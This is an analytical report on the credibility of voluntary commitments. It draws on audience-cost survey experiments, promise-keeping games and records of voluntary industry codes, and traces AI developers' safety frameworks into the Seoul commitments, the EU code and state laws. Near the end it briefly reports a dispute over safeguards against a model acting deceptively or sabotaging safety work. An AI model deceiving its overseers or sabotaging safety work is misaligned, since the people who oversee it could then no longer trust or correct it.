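Historical cases are poor evidence about audience costs, because a leader who expects a heavy penalty for backing down will avoid threats he might have to abandon. The heaviest penalties should therefore rarely occur. In a survey experiment, researchers avoid this problem by randomly varying whether the leader in a hypothetical scenario backs down.

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, gave more than a thousand American adults a story in which one country invades another. In one version, the president says the United States will stay out, and it does. In another, he threatens to use force and then does nothing. The United States stays out in both versions, so any difference in the president's approval comes from the empty threat. His approval was 16 percentage points lower when he had made the threat. The penalty appeared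 across a wide range of conditions, grew with the level of escalation, and was especially clear among politically active citizens.

Many AI commitments are promises not to do something, such as Google's 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Levy, McKoy and colleagues, in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), tested whether voters punish leaders for breaking that kind of promise too. They recruited 2,226 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and used nearly the same story as Tomz. In some versions, the president promised to stay out and then sent troops, which the researchers call "backing in". In others, he changed course after receiving new information about US interests, and military experts agreed with him.

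| What the president said | What he then did | Share who approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | 41% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops, citing new information | 51% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | 53% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | 29% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out, citing new information | 65% |

Comparing presidents who ended up doing the same thing isolates the penalty for inconsistency. Backing out of a threat lowered a president's popularity by 22 points (29% against 51%), and backing in lowered it by 12 (41% against 53%). But a president who cited new information when he backed out was 14 points more popular than one who had never made a threat. When a president cited new information for backing in, the penalty shrank to a statistically insignificant 2 points.

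A developer that drops a promise of restraint is "backing in", the kind of reversal for which evidence of a public penalty is weakest. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a replication from the summer of 2021 that again found a penalty for backing out but found none for backing in. That leaves one study in favour of a penalty for broken promises of restraint and one against.

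Levy and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how the two statements were worded. The president said what would trigger his threat (the attack continuing) but stated no conditions on his promise to stay out, which respondents may have taken to mean "at this time". If so, companies should be penalized more for breaking an if-then commitment with a clear threshold than for breaking a general promise to be careful. They left this for another study to test. They found that respondents who read no explanation were 8 points more likely to assume the president had new information when he backed in than when he backed out.

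Companies that withdraw promises usually give reasons, so the effect of new information matters for them, though it is probably weaker than it was for the president in the survey. The survey presented the new information as fact and said that experts agreed with the president, while a developer gives its own account, which outside experts may dispute. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the intelligence and the experts' agreement separately and found that each reduced the penalty, the intelligence by slightly more.

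*Is There a Trump Effect?*, an experiment run during the 2016 presidential transition, found that Republicans punished Donald Trump for backing down as much as Democrats did, which suggests that loyalty protects leaders less than one might expect. So a developer with a good reputation for safety can't assume that its admirers would overlook a broken promise.

It is hard to know whether penalties of this size would change anyone's behaviour. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz didn't compare the political damage from backing down with the damage from going to war, which matters to a leader choosing between them. The table allows a rough comparison. A president who has threatened force is 24 points more popular if he carries out the threat (53%) than if he doesn't (29%). One who has promised restraint is 10 points more popular if he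 keeps his promise (51%) than if he breaks it (41%), and this advantage disappears if he can cite new information for breaking it. These figures don't account for casualties or defeat, which the story didn't mention. A similar comparison for an AI developer would have to include the revenue and the position in the race that it would lose by keeping its promise.

### What the audience is punishing

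In Tomz's story, the president who backs down has made a threat and failed to carry it out, while the president who stays out never made one. Some respondents may dislike the threat itself. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, designed an experiment to separate this "belligerence cost" from the penalty for inconsistency, and concluded that the usual design may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency. Suppose, for example, that a president loses 16 points for an empty threat, but 6 of those come from people who object to any threat. Only the other 10 are a penalty for going back on his word.

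For AI companies, the two effects may work against each other. An investor who thought a promise to pause was foolish will be pleased when the company drops it, even if the inconsistency is a little worrying. Kertzer and Brutger found that the way audience costs work varies considerably with a leader's constituency, and the same is probably true of a company that answers to investors, staff and customers who disagree about the original promise.

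Another possibility is that people are judging competence. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019), by William Nomikos and Nicholas Sambanis, attributes most of the measured penalty to such judgments. They define competence as the ability to achieve the outcome the audience prefers or expects. Nomikos's blog post about the study, *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), reports that perceived incompetence accounted for a 28% drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did. The study also included a placebo test in which some Americans read about a foreign leader who backed down. If respondents were protecting their own country's reputation, they would have had no reason to punish him, but they punished him anyway.

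Levy and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked respondents about the president's competence, the country's reputation, and whether other countries would believe future American threats and promises. The last of these explained more of the penalty than the other two, and competence had a more limited and uneven role. The disagreement matters for AI because a developer that breaks a promise and then prospers will face very little penalty if audiences mainly punish incompetence, but will still face one if they care whether they can believe its next promise.

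Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, doubt that either penalty matters much outside surveys. They looked for audience costs in international crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. They argue that the public cares more about the substance of a policy than about whether the leader's words and deeds match. They found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Audience costs appeared only where the public wanted a hard line before the leader made any threat, and even there the costs were a secondary influence.

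They also found that leaders avoid clear commitments. Leaders usually warn of unspecified consequences, which lets them argue later that the threat didn't cover what happened. In the 1950s, for instance, the United States promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing". The escape clauses and undefined safeguards in AI policies have a similar effect, whatever the companies' motives.

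This evidence has the selection problem that Tomz set out to avoid, since prudent leaders won't make the threats that would bring the largest penalties if broken. The surveys have the opposite weakness, because they describe the broken threat in a few plain sentences and give respondents little else to think about, while real audiences may never notice the inconsistency.

Given this objection, a better test for AI would compare how much people criticise a developer that drops a promised safeguard with how much they criticise one that lacks the safeguard but never promised it. Critics of the first developer may simply want the safeguard, in which case they would criticise the second just as much. Only the additional criticism of the first developer can be attributed to the broken promise.

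### Promises when nobody is watching

The penalty discussed so far comes from an audience. People may also keep promises because they feel bound by them, which would help when outsiders can't detect a breach.

Charness and Dufwenberg's *Promises and Partnership* (2006) tested this with pairs of American students. Player A could end the game with $5 for each of them or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 five times out of six and nothing otherwise. If A got nothing, A couldn't tell whether B had kept the $14 or rolled badly. Developers' private safety work has the same feature, because whether or not an accident happens in a given year doesn't prove how careful a developer was.

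Without messages, 44% of the Bs chose to roll. When B could first send A a written note, 67% rolled. Trusting B therefore earned A about $4.40 on average without notes, less than the safe $5, and about $6.70 with them. Each condition had fewer than 50 pairs, so the true effect is quite uncertain. *Bare Promises* (2010), by the same two economists, replaced the free-form note with a choice between a ready-made promise and a blank message, and the promise had much less effect. This suggests that joint commitments in which companies sign a shared text may have less effect than commitments they write themselves.

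Charness and Dufwenberg explained their original result by guilt: B expects A to count on the promise and doesn't want to let A down. Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) tested this against a simpler explanation, that people want to keep their own word. After the students had exchanged messages, he gave half of them new partners and told only the player who would make the decision, who could also see whether somebody else had made the new partner a promise. If guilt about disappointed expectations were the main motive, players should have honoured those promises too. Roughly three quarters of players who had made a promise kept it with their original partner, but only a little over half were as generous to a new one. It made no real difference whether the new partner had received a promise from someone else.

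Ederer and Stremitzer later found, in *Promises and Expectations* (2017), that expectations do matter when the player made the promise personally. Both motives therefore seem to be real, but they apply to people's own promises. Companies' promises often outlast the people who made them, so a new chief executive or head of safety may feel little obligation to honour a predecessor's policy, even if outsiders still rely on it.

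Making a threat can also make people more likely to carry it out. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, ran a paid laboratory game in which a defender could threaten rivals who were deciding whether to enter its territory. The threats cost nothing to send, so in theory they should have changed nothing, but they deterred rivals in the early rounds and left defenders more eager to fight. A developer's announcement may likewise change what the developer does, though the experiment involved threats, and a company is much less likely than a student to act on one person's desire to be consistent.

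Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010), a meta-analysis of 45 results from the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average group that could talk cooperated more than about 84% of those that couldn't. Face-to-face discussion had a much larger effect (1.21 standard deviations) than written messages (0.46). A published policy is closer to the written messages, and rivals read it without having agreed to anything. These results therefore suggest that meetings between developers would encourage cooperation more than separate announcements, although the participants had far less to gain from cheating than a company racing to build the most capable AI.

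### Voluntary action and support for regulation

A promise that companies keep may still make binding rules less likely. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz studied this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), with experiments on three groups that push for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest environmental programmes that firms adopted voluntarily made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

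This is more relevant to AI than the surveys about presidents, because the promises came from companies and some of the respondents were officials. It suggests that a joint pledge by the leading developers would weaken demand for legislation more than a single company's policy would. Six companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026, so it covers much more of the industry than Anthropic's first framework did.

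A voluntary commitment such as the accord could help to produce a weak law while preventing a strong one, because lawmakers may find it easier to enact a practice that companies already follow but may lose interest in going further. The experiments measured what people wanted shortly after reading about a programme, and an accident or a broken promise could change their minds. Records from other industries are a better guide to whether the effect lasts.

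### From voters and students to boards, investors and officials

Officials may differ less from ordinary people than one would expect. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Kertzer (2022) compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both political elites and the public, and found that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. In an earlier experiment with members of the Israeli parliament, Kertzer, Keren Yarhi-Milo and Jonathan Renshon found that tying hands and sinking costs both affected how leaders judged another side's resolve. Leaders' views about foreign policy affected how credible they found the signals more than their political or military experience did. Two officials could therefore judge the same promise from an AI company quite differently, depending on what they already thought about AI.

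Boards and ministries decide in groups, which may make them less responsive to new promises. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups initially judged an adversary more resolved than individuals did, and then changed their minds less in response to new information. A government that has already decided a developer is reckless may therefore pay little attention to a costly safety commitment. A first commitment, made before opinions have settled, could have more influence than a stronger one made later.

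The surveys are least informative about investors. Respondents lose nothing by disapproving of a president, but an investor who sells shares or a customer who changes supplier to punish a company may lose money. Investors and customers may also profit from the company's reversal. A 12-point fall in approval can't be converted into an estimate of lost revenue or a higher cost of capital.

Executives also act on the penalty they expect, which may differ from the one they would get. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), Kertzer, Joshua Busby and colleagues compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy professionals with surveys of 13,687 members of the American public. The professionals consistently overestimated how isolationist the public was. If AI executives misjudge their audiences as badly, they may keep promises nobody cares about or drop ones that people value.

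These surveys probably overstate the penalties a developer would face from the same audience for a real reversal. *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, 2023) found that adding context to such stories weakened the effects, and news of a real reversal comes with a great deal of context, including the company's reasons, its rivals' behaviour and whatever else it announced that day. The paper found no evidence that varying how hypothetical the stories were substantively changed the results, so the use of imaginary situations, a common worry about these surveys, is probably not their main problem.

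## Records of voluntary codes in other industries

Records from chemical plants and power stations cover many years, so researchers can check whether companies that signed a voluntary code later behaved differently from similar companies that didn't. Survey respondents, by contrast, judge a broken promise within minutes of reading about it.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the main US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a code with ten principles and more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership.

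The code listed activities but set no targets for results. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could have met the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress every year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

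King and Lenox took their data from a federal register in which American factories must report their toxic emissions. The data cover 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and the others served as the comparison group. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how toxic it was, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Members tended to be larger and better known than non-members, and to pollute more than was normal for their line of business.

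Members improved no faster than non-members. In comparisons between companies, they appeared to improve more slowly, but the difference wasn't statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time. The second test is weak because it depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore put little weight on the idea that the code made members worse, and more on the absence of any benefit.

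The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the average non-member's yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while the average member's rose by only about 2. Without that comparison, the overall decline would have looked like a success for the code. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the code led activists and officials to concentrate on companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the code's effect, because it also influenced companies that never signed. Comparing AI developers that made commitments with those that didn't could understate the commitments' effect for the same reason.

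The association later replaced the codes with a management system and made outside certification mandatory from 2005. King says in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had a direct role in improving the programme. But certification doesn't seem to have changed much. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities.

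A likely reason is that the auditors certified that a company had a system for managing its emissions, not that the emissions were low. The theory section's worked example showed that better inspection can make a promise believable, but only if the inspectors check what people care about. An AI developer could likewise pass an audit of its internal controls and still release a dangerous model.

Responsible Care preceded many of the government rules covering the same activities. In an early draft of the certification study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. Defenders of voluntary commitments hope for this sequence, but it doesn't show that the code led to the laws, because the Bhopal disaster could have prompted both.

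### Promising in order to avoid a law

Companies may also make promises to avoid legislation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as deterrence. Campaigning for a law is expensive, so companies can prevent a campaign by voluntarily giving potential campaigners enough of what they want.

Suppose a strict law would be worth $10 million to the public and the campaign to pass it would cost $4 million, for a net gain of $6 million. If companies voluntarily adopt restraints worth $7 million, a campaign would add only $3 million in benefits, so it isn't worth running. The companies avoid the strictest part of the law, and the public is $1 million better off than if it had campaigned and won. If the campaign cost only $1 million, the companies would have to offer restraints worth at least $9 million. We would therefore expect companies to restrain themselves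 more where the threat of a law is greater. Maxwell and colleagues find some support for this in data on toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat, and found that companies cut releases more as membership increased.

The public is better off in this example only if the companies deliver the 7 points. The Climate Challenge, a voluntary programme that the US Department of Energy and the electric utilities ran from 1995 to 2000, is a good test because it was openly meant to avoid regulation. The Clinton administration was considering a system of tradable emissions credits, and the department said on its website that an effective voluntary effort might make legislation unnecessary. Each utility chose its own commitment to limit greenhouse gases and could leave at any time without penalty.

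Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large utilities, of which 62 signed up to a climate programme at its opening ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 never did. Utilities that join such a programme may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their emissions, so they first estimated how likely each utility was to join, using factors such as political pressure and earlier spending on pollution control. They then tested whether that likelihood predicted carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000.

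Participants as a whole did no better than non-participants. Early joiners had significantly lower emissions, but late joiners showed no improvement. The result for early joiners is less secure than it looks because the test compares emission rates during the programme, not each utility's rate before and after joining. Some early joiners may already have been cleaner, as they had spent more on pollution controls beforehand.

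The late joiners had different reasons for signing. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly for failing to join. A utility could answer such criticism by signing, whether or not it changed its practices. If AI developers behave similarly, the safety frameworks that deserve the most suspicion are those from companies that published only after most of their rivals had. A later section covers how well companies have complied.

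The study also fits the deterrence argument, though the utilities seem to have responded more to legislators than to campaigners. Utilities were more likely to join early if their state's members of Congress voted for environmental measures, but local membership of the Sierra Club, a large conservation group, made no difference. Congress passed no carbon-trading law for utilities in the following decade. The programme may have had little to do with that, although the experiments on environmental pledges in the previous section suggest that it could have reduced demand for such a law.

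Other voluntary programmes have a similar record. *Motivating without Mandates*, a review by Coglianese and Nash, concludes that even the studies that detect an effect generally find a small one.

### Asilomar

Molecular biologists did much better in the 1970s. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, described a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught her summer course, urged Berg to stop the experiment, and Mertz gave it up. Two years later other researchers, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, cloned genes in bacteria. The technique, recombinant DNA, joins genetic material from different species, and nobody knew whether it might create new diseases.

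In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the experiments that seemed most dangerous. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as experiments that involved animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Cohen and Boyer signed the letter, although they had a great deal to gain by carrying on. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the moratorium.

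About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, with lawyers and reporters present. They agreed, though not unanimously, that recombinant DNA research should resume under strict rules. Their recommendations went to a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, which issued guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines matched each type of experiment to a level of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice at P1 to airlocks and exit showers at P4. Many experiments also required weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The if-then commitments in AI safety frameworks are similar in that they match safeguards to a model's capabilities.

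The early commitment's influence on the later rules is unusually clear in this case, because the scientists who called for the moratorium also organised the conference, whose recommendations went straight to the committee that wrote the guidelines.

The moratorium was voluntary but easy to observe. It ran for seven months before the conference and covered only some experiments, and a cautious laboratory risked losing at most the credit for being first. The official guidelines that Asilomar led to had more force, because the NIH paid for the vast majority of the research and could withhold money from anyone who broke them. Scientists were also used to taking guidance from NIH committees. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, adds that the participants wanted the science to continue and didn't want others to set the rules. He wrote elsewhere, in a passage that *Trust in Science* quotes,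 that scientists feared "crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Legislators proposed various controls, but none became law, and Asilomar may have helped to prevent them.

Commercial interests soon strained the rules. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium, and that Boyer's work to commercialise them led to the founding of the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, breached the new regulations while racing to clone the insulin gene. Berg himself doubts that the Asilomar approach would work as well for issues where economic self-interest is strong.

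The NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the revision moved the burden of proof towards those who wanted special precautions. By then researchers had gained experience with the technique and the dangers looked small. A commitment has served its purpose if developers loosen it because experience suggests the dangers are small, but not if they loosen it because a rival is catching up.

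### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance collapsed under political and legal pressure. Forty-three banks launched it in April 2021 with United Nations backing. Members promised to align their lending and investment with net-zero emissions by 2050 and to set interim targets for 2030. Membership later grew to more than 140 banks.

Republican state attorneys general began investigating the alliance's six largest American members in October 2022, but all six stayed for another two years. Donald Trump won the presidential election on 5 November 2024. Later that month, Texas and ten other states sued three large asset managers, alleging that their joint climate efforts broke competition law. All six banks left the alliance before Trump took office: Goldman Sachs on 6 December, Wells Fargo on 20 December, Citigroup and Bank of America on 31 December, Morgan Stanley on 2 January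 2025 and JPMorgan Chase on 7 January.

Four large Canadian banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance together on 17 January 2025, and Japanese banks began leaving in March. In April the remaining members voted to loosen the alliance's temperature goal, but banks kept leaving. In July HSBC became the first British bank to leave. Barclays and UBS followed in August, and the alliance closed on 3 October.

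The election changed the prospects of all six American banks at once, so Goldman Sachs's departure may not have set off the collapse. If Goldman's example had been enough, HSBC would probably not have waited seven months to leave. Imitation still seems likely to have sped up the departures, since the second bank to leave attracts less criticism than the first, and the sixth attracts hardly any.

The pledge also created a legal risk because it was joint. Competitors that agree to restrict lending may be colluding, whereas a bank that sets its own climate target is not. King and Lenox note that competition law often limits how far trade associations can penalise members that break a code. AI developers that agreed among themselves to slow down, and to punish any that didn't, could face the same problem unless a government took part or exempted them.

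### Why some codes held

One commercial code did hold, that of the American nuclear utilities. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Citing the work of Joseph Rees, King and Lenox describe the institute as highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It covered few companies, and regulation limited the competition between them. The institute could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

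| Condition | Codes that held (recombinant DNA, nuclear power) | Codes that failed or had little effect | AI development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An outside body can punish a breach | Yes: the NIH could withhold grants once it had issued guidelines, and the nuclear regulator could close plants | No | Partly: some laws now cover the same ground, but the White House accord has no legal force |
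| Keeping the promise costs little against rivals | Largely | Varied: low for companies that joined only on paper, high for American banks after 2024 | No, for promises to slow down |
| Few participants | Yes | No: each had dozens or more | Yes, at the frontier |
| One member's failure hurts the others | Yes | Yes for chemicals, less clearly for banks | Yes |

AI development clearly meets the last two conditions, a shared reputation and a small group of companies, but these are probably the least important. Chemical companies also shared a reputation, and this led them to sign a code but not to cut emissions faster. The six American banks were a small group, and they left within weeks of one another.

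Outside enforcement looks more important. King takes a similar view in the Tuck article, writing that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on either pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. However, the two codes that held had both an enforcer and fairly weak commercial competition, so we can't tell from these cases whether an enforcer would be enough in an industry as competitive as AI. The insulin race suggests it might not be, since the NIH's control over funding didn't prevent a breach once there was a valuable product to win.

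Some AI commitments come closer to the successful cases than others. Anthropic's six-week training delay was short and limited, like the 1974 moratorium, but Anthropic's rivals did not agree to stop as well. The embedded evaluators that Amodei promised could work like the nuclear inspectors if they can report their findings to a regulator with the power to act on them.

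## Tracing company wording into joint commitments and laws

AI developers' promises went through many more drafters on the way to becoming law than the Asilomar recommendations did. But most of the documents are public, and comparing them shows which parts of a promise later drafters kept. The promises that can be traced through the most documents are those to hold back a model, publish a safety framework, and let outsiders test a model before its release.

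### Holding back a model

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but withheld the full version, citing the risk that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It immediately released a small version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), then larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI called this staged release an experiment and hoped it would start a discussion among developers about when to publish.

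Others could cheaply undo OpenAI's decision to withhold the full-size GPT-2. In August 2019 two computer scientists from Brown University released their own copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. When OpenAI released the original in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. The caution may have worked, the model may have been too weak to help criminals much, or OpenAI may have worried about nothing. Nobody could tell which, so the experiment gave other developers little reason to copy it.

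OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3, the next model in the series. From 2020 it sold access over the internet instead, which let it cut off abusive users. Keeping the weights private now also helped its business, so the decision was no longer much evidence that the company was careful.

In June 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, published joint recommendations for deploying them. The recommendations kept OpenAI's concern with misuse from the GPT-2 release, but mostly described how to police paying customers. They asked developers to publish rules for users, enforce them with filters and monitoring, test models for harmful behaviour and document known weaknesses. The closest they came to holding back a model was suggesting that developers approve customers' applications before they go live. They dropped staged release and did not cover what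 to do with a model that is too dangerous to release at all.

A year later, in July 2023, seven leading developers made voluntary commitments at the White House, but they still couldn't agree on how to decide whether to release a model's weights. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* notes that the companies promised to release weights "only when intended", without explaining how a company should decide. The commitments also didn't explain how the results of safety tests should affect a decision to release. Meta had published the weights of its Llama 2 model three days before the announcement. A rule against publishing weights would have ended Meta's strategy but barely affected OpenAI, so it is unsurprising that the commitments both companies signed didn't include one.

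According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the White House's framework for reviewing advanced models, finalised in August 2026, excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI resumed publishing the weights of some models in 2025.

Limited release returned in 2026 for the most capable closed models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities, and in June added another 150 organisations in 15 countries so that they could strengthen their systems. GPT-2's staged release probably had little influence on this approach, despite the resemblance, because any developer with a tool that helps both attackers and defenders has an obvious reason to give it to defenders first.

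### From Anthropic's policy to Seoul

Anthropic's September 2023 policy required the company to publish a framework and to pause if its safeguards fell short. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea, so even the first framework wasn't purely a company's invention.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, graded risks as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 called its thresholds "critical capability levels". If a model approached one before safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other precautions such as more precise testing. All three documents have the same if-then structure in different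 vocabulary, but Google DeepMind had already given itself an alternative to pausing.

OpenAI may have adopted the structure in response to Anthropic, the British government or both. Before the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. The first good practice listed in its guidance was "responsible capability scaling," a phrase very close to the title of Anthropic's policy.

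Sixteen companies then signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The commitments required each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The frameworks were to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below the thresholds. Companies such as Meta, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu thus made the same promise to pause that Anthropic had made, and it was firmer than what Google DeepMind had published four days earlier.

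The promise was less strict than that sentence suggests. Each company set its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. It could also change its approach if it published its reasons. In 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it could point to this provision, although it is debatable whether the right to change an approach lets a company abandon the commitment the approach was meant to serve.

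Another paragraph of the Seoul text has a much clearer source. The companies affirmed eight "current best practices", which are the eight headings of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), in the same order. Eight topics can be ordered in 40,320 ways, and although drafters don't order topics at random, a coincidence is unlikely because much of the wording matches too. For example, the phrase "insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights" appears in both. We can safely conclude that the Seoul text was based on the White House's.

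They also shortened it, mostly by cutting commitments on societal risks. The White House text called for watermarks or records of origin on AI-made images and audio, and for research on avoiding bias and protecting privacy. At Seoul the companies still promised to help users recognise AI-made content and to study "societal risks", but the text no longer mentioned watermarks, bias or privacy. Testing had previously covered societal risks as well as national security, but was now for "severe and novel threats".

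Copied wording proves that a later drafter had read the earlier text, but not that anyone behaved differently as a result or that the later document would otherwise have lacked such a paragraph. All seven companies that made the White House commitments in July 2023 also signed at Seoul, where they had little reason to object to repeating a promise they had already made. The promise to publish frameworks was new for most signatories, so it is better evidence of influence, even though it borrows an idea from Anthropic and hardly any of Anthropic's wording.

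### What legislators kept

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to publish and follow a safety protocol, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly one year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which kept the requirement for a published protocol, now called a frontier AI framework, but left out the bar on release.

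New York followed a similar path within a single bill. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law.

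The European Union came closest to keeping the duty to pause. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to reduce the risks first if they don't. However, each signatory defines "acceptable" for itself, and a company can decline to sign, as Meta did, and show compliance another way.

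| Document | Duty to have a framework | If safeguards fall short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Anthropic writes and publishes its own | Pause |
| OpenAI's framework, 2023 | OpenAI writes and publishes its own | No release above medium risk, no further development above high |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2024 | Google DeepMind writes and publishes its own | Hold deployment or development, or take other precautions |
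| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes, by the next summit | Do not develop or deploy |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Yes, with a copy to the regulator | Go ahead only if the company judges the risk acceptable |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Yes, publish and follow it | Whatever the company's own framework provides |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Yes, publish and follow it | Whatever the company's own framework provides |

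The duty to publish a framework remained at every step, but the two American states that tried to require developers to hold back dangerous models both dropped that requirement. One reason is that such a law requires someone to decide which risks are unacceptable, and test results are often too inconclusive for that. Anthropic couldn't tell whether its own models had crossed its biology threshold, and a court would have found it even harder. It is easy to check whether a company has published a document. The bans could also have stopped a product launch, so developers had far more reason to lobby against them than against a publishing requirement.

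### How a company's own text became enforceable

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, which it defines as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also bars developers from making misleading statements about their compliance, as Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

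The law thus turns sentences that a company wrote into legal duties. If a developer's framework promises a particular biology test before every release, releasing a model without that test is a violation, even though no legislator ever mentioned it. A developer that had promised to test "as appropriate" would probably not be in violation. Developers may rewrite their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This resembles the Seoul rule that companies could change course if they gave reasons.

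A dispute over this mechanism arose within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that risk level against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently over long periods, which it believed this model could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence.

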